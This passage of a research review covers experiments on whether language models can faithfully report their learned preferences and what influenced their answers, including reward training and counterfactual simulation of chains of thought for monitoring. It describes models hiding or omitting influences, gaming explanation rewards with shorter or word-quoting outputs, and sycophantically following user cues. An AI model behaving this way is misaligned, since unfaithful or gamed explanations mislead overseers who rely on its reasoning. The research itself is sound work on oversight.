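The fine-tuned models might instead have guessed plausible weights from the prompt, which names the character, the product and the attributes. To test this, Plunkett and colleagues gave the report prompts to the original GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which had not learned the preferences. These models' reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The form of the task therefore doesn't reveal the preferences, though it might still help a model express those it has learned.

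Another possibility is that the models inferred their weights from their own choices, as the experimenters did. They couldn't have done this by looking back at earlier choices, because they wrote their reports in separate sessions. But a model might still silently work out which of the two options in the prompt it would choose. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises this possibility about an earlier experiment in *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), in which models predicted their own behavior better than other models that had been trained on the same behavior. Working out a single choice would be of little use for reporting weights, though, because many different combinations of weights could lead Macbeth to choose condo B.

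Singh and colleagues call the experiment the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they qualify what it shows about privileged access. The models had information that an observer could not get from a single session, but an observer who collects many of a model's choices can estimate the weights too. When a decision is easy to repeat, the regression is therefore a better source than the model's report. Reports would be most useful where repeated testing is impractical, but they are also hardest to check in those cases.

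The controls don't rule out a third explanation, which Plunkett and colleagues call cached self-knowledge. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices might teach the model to choose dark condos and separately teach it that Macbeth dislikes light. When the model later reports the dislike, it would be repeating that stored fact, so the report would be accurate without depending on the process that makes the choices.

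In *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) argue that this problem affects many experiments on self-knowledge, including their own. Researchers change something inside a model and check whether its report changes too, but the intervention may affect the report directly. Morris and Plunkett expect stored self-knowledge to fail in unfamiliar situations, because training cannot supply a fact about every situation. A report that depends on the decision process would be more likely to stay accurate.

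In a related result, other researchers made a model risk-seeking with only a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to its internal activity, and the model could still report the tendency. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, interprets this more favorably, as a sign that such reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism. A vector is too simple to hold much separate information, but it could still independently push the choice and the report in the same direction, so Morris and Plunkett's objection applies here too.

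### Looking for a shared mechanism

Atkinson and colleagues tested directly whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of a model. They used open Qwen3 models of five sizes so that they could inspect the parameters. They trained the models on the choices of 100 characters and gave them no examples of reports. The study is not a fully independent replication because Plunkett worked on both studies.

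Models of all five sizes learned the choices well, with correlations of about 0.9 between installed and estimated weights. But only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to regain the moderate accuracy its reports had shown before fine-tuning. Reports from the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with negative correlations, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain.

After they adjusted the training settings for the largest model, its reports became accurate, but long after its choices did. They compared it at two points in training:

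| Correlation in Qwen3-32B | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Installed and estimated weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Estimated and reported weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

A model can thus act on a preference long before it can report it. This delay did not appear in Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, where report accuracy either improved alongside the choices or stayed low. As with Qwen3, only the large version reported accurately, and not in every run. The delay in Qwen3 also largely disappeared when the researchers let the model reason before reporting. This may be because the model can then consider how it would choose and infer its weights from that, which the separate sessions do not prevent.

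The researchers next asked where in the network the preferences were stored. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Qwen3-14B has 40. Training all of them produced inaccurate reports, while training only the first 10, 15 or 20 made the reports much more accurate. Training only later layers did not help. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to be available in early enough layers for the model's existing mechanisms for describing things to use it.

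To compare choosing with reporting, the researchers took the two versions of Qwen3-32B from the table and taught each the preferences of 32 new characters, one character at a time, by training a small set of additional parameters. They then estimated how much each part of these additions contributed to the choices and to the reports. The similarity between the two patterns of contributions, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

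This is evidence against the simplest form of cached self-knowledge, in which fine-tuning stores a description entirely separate from the preference that drives the choices. The model may still use the same stored preference for both tasks, without observing its own decision as it happens. The method also distinguishes groups better than individuals, because the two groups' scores overlap. Among 100 characters within a single model, the correlation between similarity and report accuracy was only 0.197.

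None of these models had trained on accurate reports, so the evidence for a shared mechanism applies only to reports that became accurate as a by-product of learning the choices. The second round of training, which raised GPT-4o's score from 0.54 to 0.74, might strengthen the same connection between choices and reports, or it might teach the model a separate way to produce the right numbers.

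## Training on constructed explanations of which word mattered

Plunkett and colleagues' models only had to give weights to attributes that the prompt listed. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) trained models to do a very simple version of identifying an influence themselves, which was to pick out the one word in a text that mattered most to their answer. Like Admoni and colleagues, they measured how much each word affected the model's predictions, but they built the training explanations from these measurements instead of choosing among explanations the model had written.

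### Finding the word

The procedure replaces each word of a text in turn with the placeholder "[REDACTED]" and records how far the probability of the model's original answer falls:

influence of *w* = P(original answer, full text) − P(original answer, text with *w* redacted)

One of Doi and colleagues' examples is "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative. The probabilities below are invented, starting with 0.92 for the full sentence.

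| Redacted word | Probability of "negative" | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| hate | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| waking | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| up | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| early | 0.84 | 0.08 |

"Hate" has the most influence, so the researchers use it to construct a training explanation in each of three styles.

| Style | What the model has to do | Training explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Naming (attribution) | List the most important word | hate |
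| Redacting (redaction) | Blank out the most important word | I [REDACTED] waking up early. |
| Editing (counterfactual) | Change one word so that the answer flips | I love waking up early. |

To get "love", they show the model the redacted sentence and ask it for a word that would make its second most probable answer, here "positive", very likely.

The test is the one Madsen and colleagues applied to the edited résumé. An explanation passes if the model's answer changes when the text is redacted or edited according to that explanation. The faithfulness score is the share of explanations that pass.

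Doi and colleagues mostly limited explanations to one word, because a model that changes enough of a text can flip almost any answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) show that a flip can mean little without such a limit. They asked seven models to edit descriptions of houses, patients and workers to flip the models' own predictions. The edits by OpenAI's o3 always succeeded, but when it had to raise a house's predicted value above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house allowed in 46 percent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the models usually changed too little. For predictions of income, the average share of successful edits fell from 97 to 36 percent.

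### Why the targets are only "pseudo-faithful"

Nobody has a set of explanations known to be faithful, so Doi and colleagues call their targets pseudo-faithful. These targets are more likely to pass the test than the model's own explanations, but they may still misdescribe how the model decided. Redacting words one at a time can miss cases where several words matter together.

The researchers used the 7-billion and 13-billion parameter versions (7B and 13B) of Tulu-2, an open model built on Llama 2. They compared the targets with the models' original explanations on 1,000 texts from Sentiment140, a dataset of short positive and negative social media posts.

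| Explanations that pass, in percent | Naming | Redacting | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 12.4 | 12.4 | 18.6 |
| 7B, constructed | 34.2 | 34.2 | 33.1 |
| 13B, original | 13.4 | 9.0 | 33.5 |
| 13B, constructed | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.5 |

About two thirds of the constructed naming and redacting explanations still fail, but an explanation can fail even when it names the most influential word. A model will probably still classify "I hate this awful weather" as negative if either "hate" or "awful" is redacted, so any one-word explanation would fail. Because Sentiment140 has only two possible answers, if redacting any single word flips the answer, redacting the most influential one will too. The constructed scores are therefore close to the highest that naming one word could achieve for the original models on these texts.

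### How much training helped

For each style and task, Doi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 50,000 constructed explanations. They mixed in 10,000 examples from Tulu-2's earlier training to keep the models from forgetting other skills. Each constructed example also contained the model's own answer, but they trained the model only to produce the explanation. The method takes little computing. For the larger model, constructing the data took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and training took about 13.

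Besides Sentiment140, the tasks were SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and AGNews (sorting news headlines into four topics). The table shows the percentage of explanations that passed before and after training, measured on about 5,000 new texts per task.

| | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming, 7B | 12.0 → 30.0 | 19.9 → 45.7 | 24.8 → 19.9 |
| Naming, 13B | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
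| Redacting, 7B | 10.2 → 27.1 | 24.4 → 35.5 | 23.7 → 32.3 |
| Redacting, 13B | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Editing, 7B | 17.3 → 24.1 | 7.6 → 17.0 | 8.7 → 24.9 |
| Editing, 13B | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

Fifteen of the 18 scores rose. The average gain was 12 percentage points for naming, 9 for redacting and 16 for editing. Training the models on the correct answers to the tasks instead left most scores about the same or lower, so extra practice on the tasks doesn't account for the gains.

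The gains for redacting and editing are hard to interpret because Doi and colleagues left out explanations that broke the format or the one-word limit. Before training, the models broke these rules most of the time. On SNLI, only 536 of the 13B model's edits were usable before training, compared with 4,874 afterward. The share of usable edits that passed fell from 24.3 to 19.2 percent, but the number that passed rose from about 130 to about 936. Much of what the models learned in redacting and editing was to follow the instructions. The naming scores are more trustworthy because they are based on more than 4,200 usable explanations per task both before and after training.

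Training also changed the models' answers. In Doi and colleagues' own figures, naming training on AGNews reduced accuracy from 75.0 to 53.2 percent for the 7B model and from 81.5 to 59.7 percent for the 13B model, although they report no significant drop. At least a fifth of each model's AGNews answers must have changed. If a model's answers become easier to flip, its explanations will pass more often even if it is no better at picking words.

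The same three researchers had avoided this problem in an earlier paper in Japanese, *大規模言語モデルによる自己説明の忠実性は改善するか？* ("Does the faithfulness of self-explanations by large language models improve?", 2025). They found the most influential word separately for the original model and the trained model, then checked whether each model named the word that had most influenced it. The table covers only texts where redacting that word changed the answer.

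| Named its own most influential word, in percent | Before | After | Random word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment140, 7B | 18.9 | 49.1 | 11.1 |
| Sentiment140, 13B | 34.4 | 49.7 | 11.1 |
| SNLI, 7B | 22.8 | 55.9 | 7.2 |
| SNLI, 13B | 32.2 | 67.7 | 7.2 |

This is good evidence that the explanations became more accurate about the trained models, even though the targets described the models before training. *Introspective Coupling*, by Guo, Ruis and colleagues, similarly found that trained explanations can match a model's current behavior better than they match their training targets.

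### Transfer to longer explanations

Doi and colleagues next let the models trained on one-word explanations use any number of words. On Sentiment140, the share of naming explanations that passed rose from 21.6 to 45.1 percent for the 7B model and from 23.4 to 43.5 percent for the 13B model. For redacting, it rose from 7.4 to 15.4 percent for the 7B model and from 12.5 to 17.4 percent for the 13B model. For editing, it fell from 24.6 to 23.1 percent for the 7B model but rose from 34.5 to 49.7 percent for the 13B model.

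Longer explanations have an advantage, because removing more words is more likely to flip the answer. When the researchers compared only explanations with the same number of words, from one to five, the trained models did consistently better only in the naming style.

The Japanese paper sets a harder task, in which the model must name the pair of words that together have the most influence. After one-word training on Sentiment140, the 7B model's success rate rose from 6.6 to 12.8 percent on texts where removing the pair flips the answer. A random pair would be right 6.4 percent of the time, so the model was near chance before training, and it still named the wrong pair in most cases afterward.

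### Transfer to unseen tasks

Naming also transferred to new tasks. After training on Sentiment140, the 13B model's naming score rose by 7.2 points on SNLI and 4.4 points on AGNews, about half of what it gained from training on those tasks directly. Redacting and editing did not transfer reliably.

In the Japanese paper, transfer failed badly on BabiQA, a set of short reading-comprehension questions. The original 7B model named its most influential word in 75.0 percent of the cases where that word decided the answer. After training on Sentiment140, it did so in only 19.8 percent of cases, and after training on SNLI in 5.7 percent, which is worse than picking words at random (9.3 percent). Its answers remained about 95 percent accurate throughout, even though it had become much worse at explaining them. The 13B model fell from 61.6 to 50.7 percent after training on Sentiment140, and stayed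 at about 62 percent after training on SNLI.

### Transfer from one style to another

Doi and colleagues also tested the 13B model on styles it had not seen in training and reported consistent improvement. For example, after learning to name words in Sentiment140 texts, the model was better at redacting and editing the texts so that its answer flipped. But some of these results come from very few texts. The table shows how many usable explanations the model produced for about 5,000 texts per task.

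| Trained on | Tested on | Sentiment140 | SNLI | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | Redacting | 175 | 1,382 | 1 |
| Naming | Editing | 1,069 | 783 | 622 |
| Redacting | Naming | 3,293 | 3,371 | 4,776 |
| Redacting | Editing | 96 | 410 | 30 |
| Editing | Naming | 4,793 | 4,266 | 4,683 |
| Editing | Redacting | 617 | 46 | 1 |

Training on one style sometimes made the model worse at following instructions for another. It produced 2,743 usable redactions on AGNews before training, but only one after training on naming or editing. The naming tests have by far the most data.

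Transfer between styles suggests that the model learned more than a format. It seems to have learned something flexible, much as a person who knows that "hate" makes a sentence negative can name the word, delete it or replace it. But the training explanations in all three styles come from the same influential word, so knowing in general which words express emotion would be enough to improve at all of them.

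An edit can also flip a model's answer without revealing why the model gave the original one. If a model classifies "The shop opens at nine" as positive, adding the word "terrible" may turn the answer negative, but "terrible" played no part in the original classification.

### Words that matter to the model or words that usually matter

Doi and colleagues considered whether the trained models had only learned tricks for passing the test. They listed the most common words in the 13B model's passing explanations after it was trained to name words on Sentiment140. For sentiment, these included "not", "hate", "love" and "sad". For news topics, which this model had not trained on, they included "Iraq", "Putin", "Google" and "Stocks". The researchers take this change in vocabulary as a sign that the model adapts to the task instead of relying on a fixed trick.

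But a person who knew nothing about the model would also pick these words, because "Putin" usually indicates world news and "Google" usually indicates technology. Madsen and colleagues had pointed out that a model might pass their test without being able to model itself, if it imitates people well enough both when it answers and when it explains.

Two results in the Japanese paper make this more plausible. The collapse on babiQA would make sense if the smaller model had learned what kinds of words matter in sentiment or inference tasks and applied this where it didn't fit. Training also helped much more when the model's answer was correct. On SNLI, the 7B model's success at naming the decisive word rose from 25.6 to 79.0 percent for correct answers, but only from 17.9 to 34.2 percent for wrong ones. A model that had learned which words usually matter would do well when those words determined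 its answer and badly when an unusual word had led to an error. But wrong answers may also be harder to explain for other reasons, such as low confidence.

Training a different model on the same explanations could settle the question. If the 13B model learned to name the 7B model's influential words as well as the 7B model does, the 7B model would not need special knowledge of itself to name them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a similar comparison for other types of explanation, in which models generally explained themselves better than a different model could, even a more capable one. Doi and colleagues did not run this control, so the gains in naming influential words could come largely from knowledge that any model could learn about the tasks.

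### The limits of small models

The Tulu-2 models are based on Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and struggled with instructions that newer models would follow easily, so it is unclear how much the training would add to a stronger model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models without training them on explanations. On movie reviews, the share of edits that flipped the model's answer rose from 4.2 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89.3 percent for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. The study didn't limit edits to one word, so these figures aren't comparable with Doi and colleagues' scores, but they show that size alone can greatly affect results on this kind of test.

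Kalyvas and colleagues also found that prompting can make explanations look more sensible without making them more faithful. When asked to name the important words before editing, the models more often edited words that people had marked as evidence, but the edits did not flip the answer more consistently.

Doi and colleagues' method also needs some of the model's original instruction-training data, which many companies keep private. Explanations of one word, or even five, are far simpler than the ones people usually read. Cheah and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to train explanations in ordinary prose, with a reward based on how they mention an inserted word.

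## Reinforcement learning to mention an influence only when it changed the answer

The reward depends only on whether the explanation mentions the inserted word when it changed the model's answer and omits it when it didn't. Cheah and colleagues trained two open models this way, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about 8 billion parameters each. They also tested whether models can learn to predict such influences without writing explanations.

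### The reward in four cases

In the paper's example, a model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and must choose whether the reason was (A) to be helpful or (B) to take credit. The model chooses A. The researchers then add the word "secretly" before "stayed late" and ask again.

| Answer with "secretly" | Explanation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| B (changed) | "Secretly" suggests that Jordan hid it, which fits taking credit. | 1 |
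| B (changed) | Jordan is a generous colleague. | 0 |
| A (unchanged) | Jordan stayed secretly, but finishing the report still helped. | 0 |
| A (unchanged) | Finishing the report helped the colleague. | 1 |

Cheah and colleagues describe only the cases where the answer changes. The last two rows extend their rule to cases where it doesn't. The third explanation might be honest, since a model can consider a word and decide it doesn't matter, but the reward treats it as a false claim of influence.

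A training step works as follows.

1. The researchers compare the model's answers with and without the insertion to see whether it had any influence.
2. In a new session, the model receives the changed question together with its answer, and writes 16 explanations.
3. A program searches each explanation for the inserted word and assigns a reward of 1 or 0.
4. GRPO makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

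All 16 explanations follow the same answer, so the model learns from a question only if some of them mention the word and others don't. The method is designed to train only the explanation, so the updates never apply directly to the answer.

### Balancing the insertions

Random insertions rarely change a model's answer, so a model could earn nearly the full reward by never mentioning them, without learning anything about its own decisions.

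Cheah and colleagues therefore kept generating insertions until they had equal numbers that did and didn't change the answer. On balanced data, a model that always or never mentions the insertion earns an average reward of 0.5, and its Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention, is zero.

They used two types of insertion and trained a separate version of each model on each type. The first is a random adjective or adverb. A program generates several candidate insertions using grammatical rules, and a language model picks the most natural one, though the results can still be odd, as in a question with the option of giving directions "in an tutorially organized fashion". The second is a user opinion, a sentence in which the user, a friend, a teacher or someone else favors a particular answer, which is always wrong.

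The training questions came from e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human explanations, and Social-IQA, which has questions about everyday social situations. The researchers tested the models on other questions from these datasets and on two datasets they had left out of training, StrategyQA and ComVE. In ComVE, the model has to find the sentence that violates common sense. Training on 6,000 examples took about 60 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

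### Predicting an influence

In a separate experiment, Cheah and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion changes their answer. The table shows how well Qwen3-8B's predictions correlated with the insertions' actual influence.

| Qwen3-8B, before → after | Test questions | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.239 → 0.552 | 0.139 → 0.115 |
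| User opinions | −0.049 → 0.592 | −0.005 → 0.132 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix because some results in the main text are mixed up. For user opinions, the main text reports the same scores after supervised fine-tuning as after reinforcement learning, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The appendix lists those scores, and the starting scores that the main text gives for supervised fine-tuning, only under reinforcement learning.

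Llama's supervised results are harder to determine because the appendix probably has swapped labels. It shows Llama scoring higher on the influence it wasn't trained on. Training on random words raised its score to 0.623 on user opinions but only to 0.114 on random words, while training on user opinions raised it to 0.667 on random words but only to 0.271 on user opinions. Llama's test scores also match its training scores to three decimal places in every row, which suggests another copying error.

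Qwen clearly learned to predict influences on the kinds of questions it had trained on, but the skill hardly carried over to new datasets. Its correlation on random words fell slightly. The main text gives a correlation of up to 0.691 on new datasets for supervised training, but this figure also comes from reinforcement learning.

Cheah and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned models to explain their answers in prose. The models usually did not mention the influences they had learned to predict, and often wrote that the inserted word had not affected their decision. The researchers conclude that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to detect an influence but not to disclose it.

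The training setup is a simpler explanation for this than the models hiding what they knew. The prompt named the insertion, and the model only had to reply with one word. It had no examples of bringing up an influence unprompted, so there was little reason to expect its explanations to change. The appendix tables also contain no Phi-CCT scores for these models' explanations, so it is unclear how large the gap is between detecting an influence and disclosing it.

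### Mentioning an influence

Reinforcement learning did change the prose. The table gives Phi-CCT when the models trained and tested on the same type of insertion.

| Phi-CCT, before → after | Test questions | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Random words, Qwen | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| User opinions, Llama | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
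| User opinions, Qwen | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

All four gains on test questions are far larger than their 95 percent margins of error, which are about 0.04 or less. To see what the scores mean in practice, write *h* for the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention, and *f* for the share of non-influential insertions that they mention. On balanced data:

average reward = (1 + h − f) / 2

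Phi-CCT = (h − f) / √((h + f)(2 − h − f))

The second formula is a special case of one that Siegel and colleagues derived. The square root is at most 1, so when Phi-CCT is positive, the average reward cannot exceed (1 + Phi-CCT) / 2. A Phi-CCT of 0.664 means that Llama handled at most 83 percent of user opinions correctly, mentioning an opinion if it changed the answer and omitting it otherwise. For Qwen and random words, the maximum is 70 percent, compared with the 50 percent that a coin flip would get.

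Cheah and colleagues' table doesn't support their description of the transfer to new datasets as consistent. With random words, Llama's score on new datasets was indistinguishable from zero, and Qwen's barely rose. With user opinions, Llama kept about a third of its score. Only Qwen's skill with user opinions transferred well, and its score was higher on the new datasets than on the test questions.

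User opinions may be easier because they offer a shortcut. The opinion names a specific answer, and the model can see its own answer when it writes the explanation. If it mentions the opinion whenever the two answers match, it will often be right, because an opinion that changes the model's answer usually changes it to the one the user named. The model doesn't need to know what it would have answered without the opinion. Random words offer no such clue, which would explain why the models did worse on them and why the skill transferred so poorly.

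One of the paper's examples counts against the simplest version of this shortcut. A user's family favors answer B, which Qwen would have chosen anyway, and the trained Qwen explains its choice without mentioning the family. But one example can't rule out the shortcut. Cheah and colleagues could have tested for it by separately scoring the questions on which a model already preferred the suggested wrong answer.

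### Transfer between random words and opinions

Cheah and colleagues also tested each trained model on the type of insertion it had not trained on. They report that Llama reached a Phi-CCT of 0.178 on user opinions after training on random words. They find this surprising because a model that had only learned to mention odd adverbs would have no reason to mention a teacher's opinion. They suggest that Llama learned part of a general rule connecting influence with disclosure. On this view, random words are good training data because they are too arbitrary for the model to rely on a fixed template.

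In the appendix, however, 0.178 is Llama's score on random words after training on user opinions, up from 0.048. This is the opposite of the direction the main text describes, in which Llama scored only 0.057, up from 0.038 before training.

If the appendix is right, a little transfer remains, but the argument that random words teach a more general rule loses its support. Even a Phi-CCT of 0.178 means Llama was right in at most 59 percent of cases.

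Qwen showed no transfer in either direction on the test questions. On the new datasets, training on random words raised its score for user opinions from 0.048 to 0.138. Cheah and colleagues describe transfer in this direction for Llama in the main text, but they do not discuss Qwen's small gain.

### Short explanations and empty mentions

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways a model could game this simple reward. The first is to write shorter explanations, which are less likely to mention a non-influential word by accident. They found that reinforcement learning did make explanations shorter, especially those that didn't mention the insertion. They call this a risk-averse strategy and acknowledge that it may deprive human overseers of useful context.

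The other trick is to copy large parts of the question so that the inserted word is sure to appear. To detect this, the researchers measured what share of the words in an explanation also appeared in the question. This share was not significantly higher when the model correctly mentioned the insertion. But one word is enough for the reward, and adding a word or a short sentence would hardly change the share.

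One of the paper's examples shows that an explanation can mention an influence without saying that it changed the answer. Qwen is asked whether a bicyclist riding down the road is fixing his bike. It answers no, but switches to "maybe" (option C) when the user adds that a colleague favors that answer. After training on user opinions, Qwen explains that nothing in the text relates to fixing the bike, then adds, "The colleague's answer of C is correct."

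This explanation earns the full reward. It shows that the model noticed the colleague's opinion, but it presents the opinion as correct and doesn't mention that the opinion changed the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* acknowledges that even an illogical explanation with the right words would pass its test.

The word search can also reject good explanations. In another example, the question is whether a model posing as a soccer player "is smilingly doing a shoot". Inserting "smilingly" changed Qwen's answer from yes to "maybe". Before training, Qwen explained that the original text didn't mention smiling. This explanation is reasonable but earned no reward, apparently because it used "smiling" instead of "smilingly". The version trained on user opinions gave almost the same explanation but quoted "smilingly", and earned a reward of 1.

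Cheah and colleagues note that their search recognizes some variants of a word but can miss synonyms and paraphrases. Some of the measured gain on random words could therefore come from the model quoting the inserted word more exactly, rather than better understanding what drove its answer.

Siegel and colleagues had also warned that, because the random insertions are always adjectives or adverbs, a model trained on the score might learn to exploit this by mentioning only those kinds of words. Neither the length check nor the copying check would clearly reveal this.

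### Influence labels from before training

Cheah and colleagues' main caveat is that they used the original model to label whether each insertion changed the answer, and did not update these labels during training. As training changes the model, "secretly" may stop affecting its answer about Jordan, yet the reward would still favor mentioning it. The reward may also favor leaving out a word that has begun to affect an answer.

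The reward therefore measures agreement with the original model's decisions, but a faithful explanation has to describe the current model's decisions. The researchers warn that part of the gain in Phi-CCT may come from the trained model's decisions drifting toward the old labels. That part of the gain would come from the model's behavior changing to fit its explanations. Any drift would be a side effect, because the updates target only the explanation, and it could also lower the score by moving decisions away from the labels.

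Cheah and colleagues did not measure the drift or the change in task accuracy. Both could be large, as they were when Doi and colleagues trained Tulu-2 on news headlines. As a next experiment, Cheah and colleagues propose recomputing the labels at every step.

The paper is also inconsistent about which decisions the final scores use. Cheah and colleagues write in their description of the training that the evaluation compares explanations with the trained model's current decisions, but in the limitations section they write that they used the original model's decisions for both training and evaluation.

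The printed examples fit the second account better. In each one, the original and trained versions of a model give the same answer to the changed question. In one example, a trained version of Llama answers B, but its explanation concludes that "the most logical answer is actually A". This could easily happen if the researchers had supplied the original model's answer and asked the trained model to justify it.

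If the second account is correct, drifting decisions cannot have raised the scores, because the explanations were scored against the same decisions before and after training. The whole gain would come from changes in the explanations. But those explanations would describe the original model's decisions, and we wouldn't know how well they describe the trained model's. In the main comparison by Guo and colleagues, explanations trained on old labels followed the model's current behavior only when a training term kept that behavior close to the original. To check whether the explanations here fit the trained models, someone would need to ask those models the questions again, with and without the insertions.

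## Counterfactual simulation training of the chain of thought

Hase and Potts's method, counterfactual simulation training (CST), measures each influence repeatedly as the model changes and scores an explanation by whether another model can predict answers from it. Cheah and colleagues instead measured each influence once, before training, and searched the explanations for a single word.

CST trains the chain of thought instead of a post-hoc explanation, partly so that automated monitors can scan the reasoning for signs of misbehavior. But this makes explanation harder to separate from behavior. The answer may depend on the reasoning, so teaching a model to reason differently can also change its answers.

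### One round of training

Most of the experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. A round of training has five steps.

1. The researchers make pairs of inputs. In most experiments, the original question contains a cue and the counterfactual question is the same question without it. One cue is a stray comment beside an answer, "# correct answer, do not show to LLM". Another claims that a Stanford professor favors the answer. In a separate version of the method, a language model writes a more general counterfactual, for example by asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals.
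2. The model reasons about each question and answers it, in separate sessions.
3. A simulator reads the original question, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual question. It also makes a prediction without seeing the chain of thought. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction based on it is right.
4. An untrained copy of the model rewrites the chains of thought that failed. It gets up to ten attempts to produce one that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
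5. Training makes the good chains of thought more likely and the bad ones less likely.

The researchers repeat everything after the first step for up to six rounds, so the labels keep up with changes in the model.

Suppose a prompt says that a professor favors B, and the model answers B with this cue but A without it. If the chain of thought argues for B on its merits, the simulator will predict B without the cue as well, and the chain of thought fails. It passes if it makes clear that the model would otherwise have chosen A. If the cue had no effect, a chain of thought that claims it changed the answer also fails. The score does not depend on whether the model should trust professors.

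Under the rewriting instructions for cues, the new text should argue strongly for the answer the model gives without the cue, then state that the model is changing its answer because of the cue. If the cue made no difference, the text should say so. Hase and Potts report that in the first round, typically about 80 percent of chains of thought pass without rewriting, and about 90 percent of the rest pass after it.

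Rewriting chains of thought is harder for general counterfactuals, so the researchers sample 16 per question to find more good ones. They also select counterfactual questions on which the model and the simulator disagree about the correct answer. Otherwise the simulator could often predict the model's answer just by working out its own.

### The loss, term by term

Each chain of thought earns a reward that depends on both of the simulator's predictions.

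| Prediction with the chain of thought | Prediction without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. Leaving out a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the loss for one question is:

loss = −w₁ ln p(good) − 0.4 × w₂ ln(1 − p(bad))

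Here p(good) is the probability that the model writes the good chain of thought and its answer, and p(bad) is the same for the bad one. The first term shrinks as the good text becomes more likely, and the second grows as the bad text does. The factor of 0.4 gives the second term less weight. The weights w₁ and w₂ are the absolute values of the rewards. Hase and Potts print the reward itself in both terms, but a negative reward in the second term would encourage the bad text, so they presumably mean its absolute value.

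In an invented example, both weights are 5 and the model starts with p(good) = 0.2 and p(bad) = 0.5. The loss is 8.05 + 1.39 = 9.43 (the terms are rounded). If training raises p(good) to 0.5 and lowers p(bad) to 0.1, the loss falls to 3.47 + 0.21 = 3.68. Real chains of thought have far smaller probabilities, because each is one of a vast number of possible texts.

These two terms don't stop the model's answers to the counterfactual questions from shifting toward the explanations. To prevent this, Hase and Potts add some of the counterfactual questions and the model's own outputs on them to the training data, as good examples with a weight of 1. They do this for 80 percent of the counterfactual questions in the experiments with cues and 20 percent of the general ones.

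The training can also change the model's answers to the original questions. A good example includes the answer as well as the reasoning, so an example in which the model admits following a cue also teaches it to follow the cue. The researchers acknowledge this, and found that rewards above 5 can make models follow cues more often, while lower rewards can make them follow cues less often. A reward of 5 kept the rate roughly constant for the larger models. The method thus works as explanation training partly because the researchers chose a reward at which these two effects cancel out.

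### Large gains with cues

The training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on 35 percent of questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A second set of cues, which the researchers kept for testing, changed it on 16 percent. At 16 percent, a simulator that always predicts "no change" is right 84 percent of the time without detecting anything. Hase and Potts therefore report the geometric mean, or G-mean, of two success rates:

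G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

Recall is the share of changed answers that the simulator detects. The false positive rate is the share of unchanged answers for which it predicts a change. A simulator that always predicts "no change" has a recall of 0, so its G-mean is also 0.

On SNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, CST raised recall from 12 to 87 percent and kept the false positive rate below 3 percent. Taking 3 percent for both calculations:

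- Before training: √(0.12 × 0.97) = 0.34
- After training: √(0.87 × 0.97) = 0.92

Hase and Potts report a typical gain of about 35 points with cues, and a range of 31 to 48 points in their main comparisons. The SNLI figures imply a gain of about 58 points, so they probably come from different averages, but the improvement is large in every case.

The researchers attribute the improvement to the chain of thought because the simulator did no better than before when it saw only the answers. This check could miss a change in the model's behavior, because G-mean doesn't depend on how many answers the cues change. A model could therefore follow far fewer cues without affecting the score. The larger models followed cues at a roughly constant rate, which is better evidence that their behavior stayed the same.

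One example comes from ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgments. A woman ate a donut that her husband had said he was saving for the morning, and the model must judge whether this was morally unacceptable. Without a cue, gpt-oss-120b answers yes, but it answers no when the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the reasoning in its chain of thought was that eating the donut was a minor matter. After training, the model still answers no when given the cue, but its chain of thought now contains the reasoning that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes, followed by "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

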